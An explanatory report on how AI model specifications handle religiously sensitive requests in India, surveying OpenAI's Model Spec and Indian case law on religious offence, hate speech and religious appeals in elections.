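# How language models should handle religiously sensitive content in plural democracies: the case of India

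## What is being specified, and why is religion hard for it?

A model specification, or spec, is a developer's written statement of how its language model should behave. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text. Developers use specs to train and test their models, and outsiders can use specs to hold developers accountable. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 and the current version in October 2026. Microsoft published its own rulebook a month earlier, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

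Religion is among the hardest subjects for such a document, especially in a plural democracy, meaning an elected constitutional state whose citizens belong to several religious communities with competing claims on public life. India is the largest such democracy. A rule strict enough to spare believers every insult would also stop reformers from using a model to criticise their own faith, but relaxing the rule for reformers could let agitators use the model to write slogans.

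### What a spec is and how it reaches the model

Developers in several countries now publish specs, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write one. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI commit to describing the principles a model should follow, how it should rank competing instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse.

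Model specifications are written mostly by company staff. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of employees have contributed text, that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that a group from across its departments approves the final wording. OpenAI also collects comments from the public, but a private American company still makes the decision, even when the rule affects a user in Lucknow who wants to tell a joke about a Hindu god.

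Each rule in OpenAI's Spec has a level of authority that determines who can override it. Nobody can override the hard rules, which OpenAI keeps few and mainly limits to catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of law. Most of the other rules are defaults, which the model follows unless instructed otherwise. Some defaults, such as tone, can also shift with the mood of a conversation, while others, such as objectivity, change only on explicit instruction. A user can generally get a comic insult at their own expense despite a default against abuse, but no user can get help with a bomb. A rule's rank therefore matters as much as its wording when the subject is religion. A satirist could switch off respect for deities if it were a default, but nobody could if it were a hard rule.

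The document reaches the model mainly through training. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it further to give the kinds of answers the developer wants. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) described a plan to use the draft Spec as guidelines for the people who carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. OpenAI also planned to explore how far a model could learn from the document directly. When people judge the answers, a vague rule leaves the decision to them. Two raters who both want the model to "be respectful" may disagree about whether a joke about Ganesha is respectful.

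Standing instructions steer a model after it has been trained. An operator is a business or body that builds a product on a developer's model (OpenAI calls operators "developers"). It can write a message that the model receives before anything the user types. A temple trust might instruct its chatbot to treat the temple's deity with reverence, and a newspaper might ask for neutral language about every faith. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, operators direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

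OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Spec with a published set of scenarios, meant to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Spec and gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation that users bring. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong in a setting unlike the ones it trained on. A model that handles English questions about Christianity well may therefore do worse with a question in Bhojpuri about a local saint, and detecting this would require a test in Bhojpuri.

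OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model cannot work out the right behaviour solely from an instruction to be helpful and safe. In its view, intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success has an objective measure, as in mathematics, but cannot by itself settle which values to trade against which. The company has since put more weight on judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its October 2026 announcement, argues that models must understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions never mention. This leaves open whose values should prevail when a devout user and a sceptical one want opposite things.

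OpenAI considers a rule well written if one reader can take a realistic request and write an answer that a second reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. Existing specs often fall short of this standard. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave twelve leading models requests that set one principle against another, and traces differences in the models' answers to contradictions and ambiguities in the specs. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the October version much like its predecessor in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Such examples are of little help with requests about religion, which are very often difficult.

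### Four things that people run together

Suppose Hindus and Muslims in an Indian town dispute a shrine where a Muslim saint is buried. A comedian mocks the saint's miracles. An anonymous leaflet calls the saint's devotees vermin. A man with a loudspeaker urges an angry crowd to drive the devotees out that night. A historian writes that the shrine stands on the ruins of a temple.

The comedian has caused religious offence, which is the hurt believers feel when someone mocks or criticises a deity, prophet, scripture or practice. The leaflet is hate speech because it degrades people for the group they belong to. The man with the loudspeaker is guilty of incitement, which means urging others to violence, discrimination or hostility in a way likely to cause it. The historian has made a claim about the past, which is true or false regardless of how anyone feels about it.

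Each of these judgments requires different evidence. To judge the offence, one would have to ask the believers, who may disagree with each other. The leaflet's contempt is plain from its wording and its target. Whether the loudspeaker is dangerous depends on the crowd, the hour and how tense the town already is. The historian's claim has to be checked against archaeological and archival evidence.

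In real disputes, criticism of a religion and attacks on its followers are mixed together. A devotee hurt by the comedian may sincerely describe the joke as an attack on the whole community, and a politician who wants to degrade that community can insist that he criticised only its doctrines. Practices such as veiling or the veneration of cows are hard to classify, since ridicule of something people do every day easily becomes ridicule of the people. Context also matters: the historian's sentence is scholarship in a journal, but closer to incitement when a crowd chants it outside the shrine on a festival night.

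A spec with a single rule against content that offends religious people would treat the comedian, the historian and the leaflet alike. If the rule instead favoured open criticism, it would allow a leaflet phrased as theology. Even a spec that distinguishes all four has to define what the model should do when one request raises two of them.

### Neither a speaker nor a platform

Most thinking about offensive speech starts with what the speaker meant. If one preacher quotes a violent verse to condemn it and another quotes the same verse to rouse a mob, listeners tell the two apart by intention. With a chatbot, the intention that matters most is the user's, and it is usually hidden. OpenAI gives this as one reason for writing detailed rules, saying that a model has only the current interaction to go on and "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use".

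The 2024 draft used shoplifting to illustrate the difficulty. It said the model should decline to give a user tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should list common methods for a shopkeeper who asks what to look out for. OpenAI acknowledged that someone could misuse the shopkeeper's list, and treated that as human wrongdoing to be handled under its usage policies. Someone who wants hateful material can likewise pose as a person studying it. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 version adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what a person wants. This may help the model understand a regular user, but it gives the model little information about who else will hear the words.

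Unlike a chatbot, a platform such as Facebook or YouTube hosts what other people have written. It often acts after publication, when it can see who has complained and how fast a post is spreading, and it can label a post or limit its reach without removing it. A chatbot composes the text itself, before anyone has read it. The reply goes to one user, with no offended neighbour there to report it, and that user may delete it or read it out to a thousand people. When a platform takes down an essay, the author has a grievance and some readers may notice that it is gone, but if a chatbot declines to write the essay, only the person who asked will know.

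A model's answers can reach many people even though each conversation is private. If a model had 100 million weekly users and one in ten thousand of them asked in the same week who had started a riot, it would give 10,000 answers. Any slant from its training could appear in all of them, and hardly anyone would be comparing the answers.

A chatbot can be compared to a word processor, with whoever publishes the text as the speaker, but how well the comparison holds depends on the task. It is fairly persuasive for a translation, since the content comes from elsewhere. It is weaker when the user types a dozen words and the model writes an entire speech, including the choice of whom to blame. It fails when the user asks a question of fact, because they want the model's answer and have nothing of their own to publish.

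The model's behaviour is also only part of what protects people. OpenAI stresses that its Spec covers only the model, while the whole product includes monitoring and enforcement of usage policies. A spec can therefore allow some requests that a few people will abuse, provided the other safeguards work.

### India in brief

India's most recent completed census, in 2011, put Hindus at about 80 per cent of the population and Muslims at about 14 per cent, or some 172 million people. Christians made up a little over 2 per cent and Sikhs a little under 2 per cent, with smaller numbers of Buddhists, Jains and others. Who counts as a minority varies by state, since Sikhs are the majority in Punjab and Christians are the majority in several north-eastern states.

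In Indian usage, the word "communal" refers to hostility between religious communities and lacks the friendly sense it has in "communal garden". A riot between Hindus and Muslims, for example, is a communal riot.

India is also a very large market for chatbots. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there in February 2026. By November, the head of its Indian business, Prabhjeet Singh, said that India had more weekly users than any other country and that their number had doubled since January. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes that Singh gave no January baseline, so the new total cannot be calculated. According to 杨's (2026) article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*, Singh also said that most of India does not use English as its main language and that the company's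 real focus is Hindi and the regional languages. Rules that work only in English would therefore not work for many of the people OpenAI most wants to reach.

The constitution protects speech in Article 19(1)(a), which gives all citizens the right to freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) then allows the state to impose "reasonable restrictions" by law, on a closed list of grounds:

- public order
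- national security
- India's sovereignty and integrity
- good relations with other countries
- decency or morality
- defamation
- contempt of court
- incitement to commit an offence

Article 19(2) of India's Constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech. The list includes incitement to an offence, but not religious offence, hatred of a group or error about history. India still has criminal laws against some insults to religion, and anyone who defends such a law must tie it to one of the listed grounds, usually public order.

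### Six requests

On an ordinary day, a user might ask a chatbot for a joke about a deity or a prophet. A student might ask for a critical essay on a scripture that millions of people hold sacred, and someone who has just read about a riot might ask who was to blame.

The other three come from people who need the text for a task. The organiser of a religious procession that may pass through a neighbourhood of another faith asks for slogans for the marchers to chant. A campaign worker asks for an election speech that appeals to voters' religion. A fact-checker pastes in a hateful post in one Indian language and asks for an accurate translation into another.

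## What do Indian courts punish as religious offence?

India's criminal code forbids insulting a religion with malice, stirring up hatred between religious groups, deliberately wounding a believer's feelings face to face, and spreading rumours that set communities against each other. Since the 1950s the Supreme Court has narrowed these offences, mostly by asking what the speaker intended and how likely the words were to cause disorder. India has no law against blasphemy as such, and a person may write that a god does not exist or that a scripture is false without committing a crime.

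### The offences and their elements

The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), India's criminal code, replaced the Indian Penal Code (IPC) of 1860 in July 2024. It renumbered the religious offences and added mentions of electronic communication to some of them, but changed little else. Most of the case law uses the old section numbers, so this report gives both.

| Offence | IPC | BNS | What the prosecution must show | Longest prison term |
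|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outraging religious feelings | 295A | 299 | An insult, or attempted insult, to the religion or beliefs of a class of citizens, with the deliberate and malicious intention of outraging their religious feelings | 3 years |
| Promoting enmity | 153A | 196 | Words that promote or try to promote enmity, hatred or ill-will between groups on grounds such as religion, or an act that harms harmony between groups and is likely to disturb the peace | 3 years, or 5 in a place of worship |
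| Wounding religious feelings | 298 | 302 | A word or sound in someone's hearing, or a gesture or object in their sight, with the deliberate intention of wounding their religious feelings | 1 year |
| Public mischief (the form that concerns religion) | 505(2) | 353(2) | False information, a rumour or alarming news, intended or likely to promote enmity between groups | 3 years, or 5 in a place of worship |

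Section 299 can apply when only one community is offended, whereas section 196 concerns relations between communities. Section 302 covers mocking a worshipper in person, and requires neither malice nor a threat to the peace. Only section 353 depends on how reliable the information is, and it exempts a speaker who had reasonable grounds to believe a report, passed it on in good faith and meant no harm. The related offence in section 197 includes claiming that members of a religion cannot be loyal to the constitution.

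None of these sections uses the term "hate speech". The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, reported in 2017 that no Indian law defined the term. The Supreme Court quoted this finding in *Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay v. Union of India* (2026).

A criminal case usually begins with a First Information Report (FIR), the police record that opens an investigation. The police can then arrest a suspect without a warrant if the charge is one of the more serious of these offences. However, a court cannot take up a charge under sections 299, 196 or 353 without the government's permission, known as sanction. In August 2026 the Supreme Court ended a case against the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi because the state government had never sanctioned the prosecution. A private complainant had accused Gandhi of spreading communal disharmony with remarks about the Hindu nationalist thinker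 V. D. Savarkar (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Quashes Hate Speech Case Against Rahul Gandhi*).

### The pamphlet behind section 295A

Section 295A was a late addition to the penal code. In 1924 a Hindu bookseller in Lahore named Rajpal published *Rangila Rasul* ("The Colourful Prophet"), an anonymous satirical pamphlet about the marriages of the Prophet Muhammad. The colonial authorities prosecuted Rajpal under section 153A, the only plausible charge available, and won. In 1927 Justice Dalip Singh of the Lahore High Court overturned the conviction. Singh disliked the pamphlet but held that section 153A protected living communities from attack and did not forbid polemics against a long-dead religious leader.

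The acquittal set off protests among Muslims, and within months the colonial legislature passed section 295A to fill the gap in the law. The committee that examined the bill worried that it might punish reformers who shocked believers in good faith to make them notice an abuse in their own religion. It therefore required malice as well as deliberate intention. In 1929, with the new law in force, a young Muslim stabbed Rajpal to death.

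### Does an insult have to threaten public order?

After independence, the government had to defend section 295A as a protection of public order, since Article 19(2) does not mention religious offence.

The challenge came from the editor of *Gaurakshak*, a monthly magazine whose name means "cow protector". According to Legal Wires' *Case Study*, the police chief of Kanpur complained about an article the magazine published in November 1952. After being convicted under section 295A, the editor asked the Supreme Court to strike the section down, arguing that it covered insults that would never lead to disorder.

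In *Ramji Lal Modi vs The State Of U.P* (1957), five judges of the Supreme Court of India rejected the argument. They noted that the constitution allows restrictions "in the interests of" public order, a wider phrase than "for the maintenance of" public order. A law could therefore forbid acts that tend to cause disorder, even if none follows in a particular case. They also read section 295A as punishing only the "aggravated form of insult", made with deliberate and malicious intention, and not careless or unwitting insults. They held that such an aggravated insult had a "calculated tendency" to disrupt public order.

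Under that reasoning, prosecutors who have proved a malicious insult need not also show that anyone was likely to riot. A mild joke told with malice therefore carries more legal risk than a savage one told without it.

Three years later, in *The Superintendent, Central Prison, Fatehgarh v. Ram Manohar Lohia* (1960), another five judges of the Supreme Court of India required a closer link between speech and disorder. Lohia, a socialist politician, had urged farmers in Uttar Pradesh not to pay increased charges for irrigation water. A state law made it a crime to encourage people to withhold taxes and other dues, and the state argued that any call to break the law endangers public order. The judges struck down the provision and held that the 1957 ruling had never meant that a "remote or fanciful connection" with public order was enough. The connection had to be proximate, meaning close and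 real.

Lohia returned to the court a few years later, after a magistrate in Bihar had ordered his detention without trial. Emergency rules allowed this to protect "public order", but the magistrate had written "law and order". A majority of the Supreme Court of India ordered his release in *Dr. Ram Manohar Lohia v. State of Bihar and Others* (1965), which lawyers usually cite by its 1966 law report.

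Justice Hidayatullah explained the difference with three circles, one inside another. The largest is law and order, which almost any breach of the law disturbs. Inside it is public order, which an act disturbs only if it affects the community at large. The smallest is the security of the state. In his example, two drunkards who fight disturb law and order, but if they come from rival communities and one tries to rouse communal passions, there is reason to fear public disorder.

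The first Lohia case sets a test for whether a law is valid, and the second sets one for whether a disturbance is serious enough. Neither overruled the 1957 decision. Benches of two or three judges decided the later speech cases, and under Indian practice they cannot overrule a bench of five. They have limited section 295A and related sections but left the 1957 decision in place.

### Whose reaction counts?

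Almost any remark about religion will upset somebody, so a court has to decide whose reaction to use as the standard. Indian judges took their standard from a 1946 sedition ruling, in which Justices Bose and Puranik of the Nagpur High Court held that they must judge an article by its effect on "reasonable, strong-minded, firm and courageous men", and not on people "who scent danger in every hostile point of view".

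The Supreme Court applied this standard to communal speech in *Ramesh v. Union of India* (1988). State television was broadcasting *Tamas*, a serial about the violence between Hindus, Sikhs and Muslims around the partition of India in 1947. A viewer asked the court to stop the broadcast because he believed it would stir up hatred. Two judges of the Bombay High Court had watched the whole serial and found that it showed how extremists on both sides had manipulated ordinary people. The Supreme Court agreed, and expected an average viewer to learn from the story rather than imitate the rioters.

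In *S. Rangarajan v. P. Jagjivan Ram* (1989), the Supreme Court restored the public screening certificate of *Ore Oru Gramathile*, a Tamil film that criticised the reservation of government jobs by caste. The Madras High Court had cancelled the certificate. The Supreme Court held that the state may suppress speech only if the danger is not remote or conjectural and the words are as closely tied to the feared action as a "spark in a powder keg". It also held that the state cannot suppress a film because opponents threaten demonstrations or violence, since the state has a duty to protect the screening.

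Under the two rulings, an objection from the most easily offended viewer or the most violent one is not enough to justify a ban. But the 1989 test depends on where the words are spoken as well as on what they are.

### What makes the words criminal?

In *Bilal Ahmed Kaloo v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the enmity offences in sections 153A and 505(2) require speech involving at least two communities. Kaloo, a young Kashmiri, had allegedly told Muslims in Hyderabad that the Indian army was committing atrocities against Muslims in Kashmir. A trial court convicted him under both sections, among other charges. The Supreme Court overturned those two convictions because the sections concern feelings "between different" groups, and stirring up one community's feelings without reference to another does not satisfy them. The court did not consider the army a religious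 community.

*Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) concerned section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages. In November 2012 police in Maharashtra arrested a young woman who had questioned on Facebook why Mumbai had shut down for the funeral of Bal Thackeray, the founder of a Hindu nationalist party. They also arrested a friend who had clicked "like". The police used section 66A, and Abraham notes in *Trends in Religion-Based Hate Speech* that they at first used section 295A as well, although no religious issue was involved.

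When the Supreme Court struck down section 66A, it distinguished discussion of a cause, advocacy of a cause and incitement. Dhariwal's *The Telangana Hate Speech and Hate Crimes (Prevention) Bill, 2026* (2026) summarises the holding as protecting discussion and advocacy, with Article 19(2) applying once speech amounts to incitement. An essay arguing that a scripture oppresses women is discussion, a call for believers to abandon the scripture is advocacy, and a call to burn down a temple that teaches it is incitement.

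This distinction fits poorly with section 295A, which makes a malicious insult a crime even if it incites no one. The court did not have to resolve the conflict because it was ruling on section 66A.

Two years later the court applied the word "malicious" to a case about a magazine cover. In 2013 *Business Today* had depicted M. S. Dhoni, then captain of India's cricket team, as the god Vishnu, holding products he endorsed, including a shoe, in his many hands. A complainant in Andhra Pradesh began a case under section 295A. In *Mahendra Singh Dhoni v. Yerraguntla Shyamsundar* (2017) the Supreme Court quashed it, holding that neither Dhoni nor the editor had shown any malicious intention. Without that intention, the cover was not a crime under the section, even though it hurt some Hindus.

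During a debate in June 2020, the television presenter Amish Devgan called Moinuddin Chishti, a medieval Muslim saint whom many Hindus also revere, a robber. Police in several states opened cases. Devgan apologised and said he had meant to name a medieval sultan. In *Amish Devgan v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to end the investigation, but it combined the cases in Ajmer, the city of the saint's shrine, and protected him from arrest as long as he cooperated.

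The judgment sets out what a court should weigh:

- who the speaker is, since an influential person reaches more people and carries more authority
- what the words convey, including whether they attack a group's dignity or contribute to a debate
- where, when and to whom the speaker addressed them
- what the speaker intended
- what harm was likely to follow

The court gave no formula for combining these. Dhariwal notes that it thought a universal definition of hate speech would be hard to write because so much depends on the harm and the circumstances. This approach lets courts distinguish a comedian from a minister who uses the same words, but makes the result harder to predict than a single test would.

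### The poem at the wedding

The fullest recent statement of the law comes from a case about a poem. In December 2024 Imran Pratapgadhi, an opposition member of parliament, attended a mass wedding in Jamnagar, Gujarat, and later posted a 46-second video of it with an Urdu poem playing in the background. The poem's speaker addresses the "blood thirsty", promises to meet injustice with love, and vows that if the bodies of loved ones threaten the throne, "we will bury our loved ones happily". A local man complained that the poem incited one community against another and hurt religious feelings. The police registered an FIR under sections 196, 197, 299 and 302, among others.

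The Gujarat High Court asked Pratapgadhi to name the poet. He swore an affidavit that relied partly on ChatGPT and attached a screenshot. The affidavit attributed the poem to either Faiz Ahmed Faiz or Habib Jalib, two celebrated Pakistani poets. The government's lawyer later called this attribution entirely wrong. The High Court refused to stop the case. It reasoned that the poem "certainly indicates something about the throne" and that replies to the post showed a disturbance of social harmony.

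In *Imran Pratapgadhi v. State of Gujarat* (2025), two judges of the Supreme Court of India quashed the FIR. They found that the poem mentioned no religion, caste or community and that its throne stood for unjust rulers. They called it "ridiculous" to suggest that Pratapgadhi had meant to outrage religious feelings. They also confirmed that section 196 requires a guilty intention, as its predecessor had. Courts must judge the words by their effect on strong-minded people, not on people who see every criticism as a threat to their own power.

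Under the new code of criminal procedure, when an alleged offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three but less than seven years, an officer may, with a senior officer's permission, spend up to 14 days on a preliminary inquiry before registering an FIR. The court also held that police should normally do this when the accusation rests on spoken or written words. Even without an inquiry, the officer must read or hear the words and consider what they mean, and cannot rely only on a complainant's statement that a poem promotes hatred.

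### The rulings of 2026

The court has since dealt with both kinds of complaint, that the police pursue harmless speech and that they ignore dangerous speech.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court upheld guidelines from an earlier judgment on social media cases, under which police must not "mechanically" register cases over harsh or offensive political speech, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court upholds guidelines on preliminary inquiry before FIR* (2026). The same month it heard a petition against the film *Ghooskhor Pandat*, roughly "The Bribe-Taking Pandit", whose title a Brahmin organisation found offensive. The film-makers withdrew the title, so the court did not have to rule on it. Supreme Court Observer's *2026 Supreme Court mid-year review* (2026) reports that the judges said viewers cannot be "over-sensitive", but also that the title was against morality and public order. Justice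 Bhuyan, who had sat in the Pratapgadhi case, repeated in a separate opinion that the state's restrictions on speech must not be "fanciful and oppressive", according to SCC Online's *Free speech not a licence to vilify communities*.

The largest case ended on 29 April 2026. Thirteen petitions, some alleging hate speech against Muslims and others against Hindus, sought new rules from the Supreme Court of India or investigations under its supervision. Several concerned claims during the Covid-19 pandemic that Muslims were deliberately spreading the virus. Two judges dismissed all the petitions. They held that only legislatures can create crimes and that existing offences cover hate speech, and they attributed the problem to "selective, delayed, or inconsistent" enforcement. They also held that police must register a First Information Report (FIR) whenever a complaint discloses an offence for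 which they can arrest without a warrant, and that the government's approval is needed only later, when a court takes up the case.

The judges also considered two speeches that politicians of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) gave in Delhi in January 2020, shortly before deadly riots there. The best-known slogan was about *gaddar*, or traitors. The judges agreed with the Delhi High Court that the speeches showed no offence for the police to investigate. The High Court had found that the speeches named no specific community and did not incite violence. The petitioner, the Communist politician Brinda Karat, asked for a review, but the court refused, according to LiveLaw's August report, *Supreme Court Dismisses Brinda Karat's Review Plea Against Supreme Court's Clean Chit* (2026).

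Reading the slogan this way follows from section 196's emphasis on groups, but it favours speakers who don't name their target. A listener in Delhi that winter, during largely Muslim-led protests against a citizenship law, could infer that the slogan meant Muslims. The 2020 approach, which considers the speaker, place and moment, gives a court more room to draw the same inference.

The police now have instructions that are hard to reconcile. Under the April ruling, they have no discretion once a complaint discloses an offence, while the Pratapgadhi ruling requires them to read the words carefully and normally to hold an inquiry first. An officer can follow both by treating the inquiry as a special procedure for speech offences punishable by three to seven years in prison. But an officer can also cite the April ruling to act quickly against one speaker and the Pratapgadhi ruling to act slowly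 against another.

A claim about history can easily lead to a criminal case, as one from Chhattisgarh shows. In April 2025 Rupnarayan Ekka, a social worker, posted on Facebook that a Brahmin, not the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, had imposed a historical levy known as the "breast tax". The chairman of a Brahmin society complained, and police opened a case under sections 299 and 353(2). On 4 December 2026 the Supreme Court granted Ekka protection from arrest (Yadav, *Supreme Court grants anticipatory bail to social worker in hate speech case*). The order did not decide whether the post was true or criminal.

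### Karnataka's attempt at a definition

Some states want a broader offence. In December 2025 Karnataka's legislature passed a bill that defines hate speech as any public expression meant to cause injury, discord or hostility against a person, "alive or dead", or a group, out of bias on grounds such as religion, caste or sexual orientation. A first offence would carry one to seven years in prison, and a repeat offence two to ten. The comparable offences in the BNS carry a maximum of three years and no minimum.

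The bill is not in force. The state's governor reserved it for the President of India, objecting among other things to its vague definition, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka Governor withholds assent on Hate Speech Bill, sends for Presidential assent*. Dhariwal reports that the national Home Ministry then advised that existing laws already covered most of the bill's subject. As of 31 August 2026, a near-copy was before a committee of Telangana's legislature.

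The definition would undo several of the limits described above. Unlike the 1997 ruling, it does not require that two communities be involved, and it does not require malice. The words "alive or dead" would also remove the distinction that led Justice Singh to acquit the publisher of *Rangila Rasul*. The Telangana version exempts works of literature, art and learning, but only if someone shows that publishing them is justified as being for the public good.

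### One verse, every test

A student in Pune posts four lines on Instagram during the festival of Ganesha, the elephant-headed god whom Hindus worship as the remover of obstacles:

> Remover of obstacles, what do you charge?
> The sweets are so small and your belly's so large.
> You block up my road and then clear it for pay;
> the clerk at the town hall works just the same way.

The jokes draw on Ganesha's own tradition, in which he loves sweets and places obstacles as well as removing them. But the verse compares him to a corrupt official, and a devotee complains to the police.

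Under section 299, the court first considers the student's intention. The last line suggests that the real target is the clerk, and the Dhoni ruling protects a comic use of a god's image that shows no malice, so the case should fail on these facts. But if the police find messages in which the student says the aim was to make devotees weep with rage, the student could be guilty under the 1957 ruling, which treats a malicious insult as a threat to public order in itself. The rulings of 1989 and 2015 would still point to acquittal, because the verse creates no immediate danger of disorder and incites nobody. A trial judge has to follow the 1957 ruling because it came from a five-judge bench, but the later cases give the judge good reason to demand strong evidence of malice.

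The result is different under section 196, the enmity offence. The 1997 ruling requires a second community, and the verse mentions only one religion, so the charge fails no matter how malicious the student was. A charge under section 353(2) fails for the same reason, and also because a joke about a god's fees is hardly false information or alarming news. If the student adds the caption "and this is what they worship, while we worship the one true God", the caption introduces a second community and the charge under section 196 becomes arguable.

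Section 302 can apply to a version of the act that the other provisions don't cover. If the student leans over a grandmother at prayer and recites the verse to hurt her, the deliberate intent to wound one listener is enough. The prosecution doesn't need to prove malice towards Hindus as a class, the involvement of a second community or any danger of a riot.

Suppose a Muslim councillor reads the same verse through a loudspeaker as a Ganesha procession passes, in a town where Hindus and Muslims fought the week before. The strong-minded listener of the 1988 standard might still be unmoved. Under the 2020 approach, the reading would be judged far more severely because of the councillor's influence, the crowd and the recent violence. The reading might also be the spark that the 1989 test requires, and the disturbance would now fall within public order, not just Hidayatullah's outer circle. If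 a mob threatened a peaceful poetry reading instead, the 1989 ruling would require the police to protect the poet.

The Pratapgadhi ruling helps the student mainly before a case is registered, because a police officer should first read all four lines and normally hold an inquiry. It helps less on whether the poem is an offence, because the poem in Pratapgadhi mentioned no religion, while the student's mocks a god by his title.

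An older case about a much harsher attack also leaves the matter unsettled. The government of Uttar Pradesh had seized copies of a book on the Ramayana, a Hindu epic, by the rationalist leader Periyar, calling it "sacrilegiously, outrageously objectionable". The government lost in the Supreme Court of India in 1976 because it had failed to state the grounds for its opinion, so the ruling left open whether the book itself was criminal.

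The four lines are the same in every version of the story. A chatbot that wrote them could check for a second community or a false report, but it could not detect the student's private messages, the grandmother or the procession.

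## When does Indian law stop political speech that appeals to religion?

A court can void an Indian politician's election over a speech that breaks none of the criminal laws on religion. Candidates may not ask for votes on the ground of religion, even if they ask politely and the crowd stays calm. The law is much more permissive about criticism of the government. It also allows argument about past communal violence, because the courts have settled less of that history than partisans often claim.

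### The ban on religious appeals

Section 123 of the Representation of the People Act, 1951, lists the "corrupt practices" that can void an election. Subsection (3) covers appeals to voters to support or reject someone because of "his religion, race, caste, community or language". The appeal must come from a candidate, the candidate's agent or someone speaking with the consent of the candidate or election agent, and its purpose must be to help that candidate or harm another. Subsection (3A) covers attempts to promote enmity or hatred between classes of citizens for the same purpose, and resembles the enmity offence in section 196 of the BNS.

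Courts enforce the ban after the vote. A voter or a losing candidate petitions the state's High Court, which can declare the election void. The President can then bar the offender from standing or voting for up to six years. Because the penalty is heavy, judges demand proof close to the criminal standard.

### What the "Hindutva" judgment decided

In December 1987 Ramesh Prabhoo won a state by-election in Vile Parle, a suburb of Bombay, for the Shiv Sena, Bal Thackeray's party. Thackeray made three speeches for him. In one he said the party was fighting "for the protection of Hinduism" and did not care for Muslim votes. In another he said voters should lead Prabhoo to victory "in the name of religion". The Bombay High Court voided the election, and both men appealed. Their lawyer argued that the speeches were about Hindutva (roughly "Hinduness"), the Hindu nationalists' name for their ideology,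 and that the word refers to Indian culture and not merely to a religion.

In *Dr. Ramesh Yeshwant Prabhoo v. Shri Prabhakar Kashinath Kunte & Others*, Verma (1995) accepted much of the argument about the word "Hindutva" but dismissed both appeals. Writing for three judges of the Supreme Court, he relied on earlier rulings that Hinduism is too varied to define. He wrote that Hindutva is ordinarily understood as "a way of life or a state of mind", and that using the word is not automatically a religious appeal. Judges must ask what the audience would have understood.

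By that test all three speeches were corrupt practices, since Thackeray had asked Hindus to vote for Prabhoo because he was Hindu. The first speech also promoted enmity, because Thackeray had called Muslims snakes and used a slur for circumcised men. Verma upheld subsection (3) on the ground that it protects "decency", one of the constitution's permitted grounds for restricting speech. A petitioner therefore does not have to show that a religious appeal threatened public order.

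Politicians often cite the case as a ruling that Hindutva is a way of life. They tend to leave out that Thackeray and Prabhoo lost, and that the judges expected some speakers to use the word to stir up communal feeling. Even so, the court's description of Hindutva helped Hindu nationalists. Suresh, a retired judge, argued that the court had virtually given communal parties a licence to invoke religion in elections. He pointed out that in its next judgment the court cleared another Shiv Sena politician, Manohar Joshi, who had said that the first Hindu state would be established in Maharashtra. The judges condemned the statement but treated it as a hope, not a request for votes.

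One of the sources Verma quoted also fits poorly with his benign reading. It described Hindutva as a strategy for "obliterating the differences" between India's cultures, which a member of a minority could reasonably find threatening.

### Whose religion counts?

Under the 1995 judgment, "his religion" meant the religion of the candidate or of a rival. A Hindu candidate could urge Muslims to support him as Muslims without breaking subsection (3), because the religion he invoked was not his own.

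On 2 January 2017 the Supreme Court rejected this reading by four votes to three in *Abhiram Singh v. C.D. Commachen*, a case that arose from a 1990 election. Justice Lokur, writing for the majority, held that the ban also covers appeals to the religion of the voter, the agent or anyone who speaks with the candidate's consent. He relied mainly on the purpose of a 1961 amendment. Before then the ban had covered only a "systematic" appeal, which the law minister, A. K. Sen, said was impossible to prove. Parliament removed that word to widen the ban, so the majority did not believe that adding "his" in the same amendment had narrowed it. Lokur thought that social media and mobile phones had made a broad ban more necessary. Chief Justice Thakur added that elections are a secular activity of the state, in which religion should play no part.

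Justice Chandrachud dissented, joined by Justices Goel and Lalit. He argued that "his" grammatically refers to the candidate or rival, and that courts should read a law strictly when it can take away a person's right to vote. He also quoted Sen, who had told Parliament that he added "his" to make the target of the ban clear. Sen gave "I am a Bengali, you are all Bengalis, vote for me" as an example of a forbidden appeal, and distinguished it from a complaint that the authorities were suppressing the Bengali language.

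The dissenters also worried about groups that had suffered because of their religion or caste. The constitution recognises such groups and allows special measures for some of them. Chandrachud argued that these groups need elections to press their claims. He wrote that stopping candidates from promising to remedy these injustices would "reduce democracy to an abstraction". Renu Chakravartty, a member of Parliament, had given a similar warning in 1961 that people who criticised caste oppression would face charges of corrupt practice.

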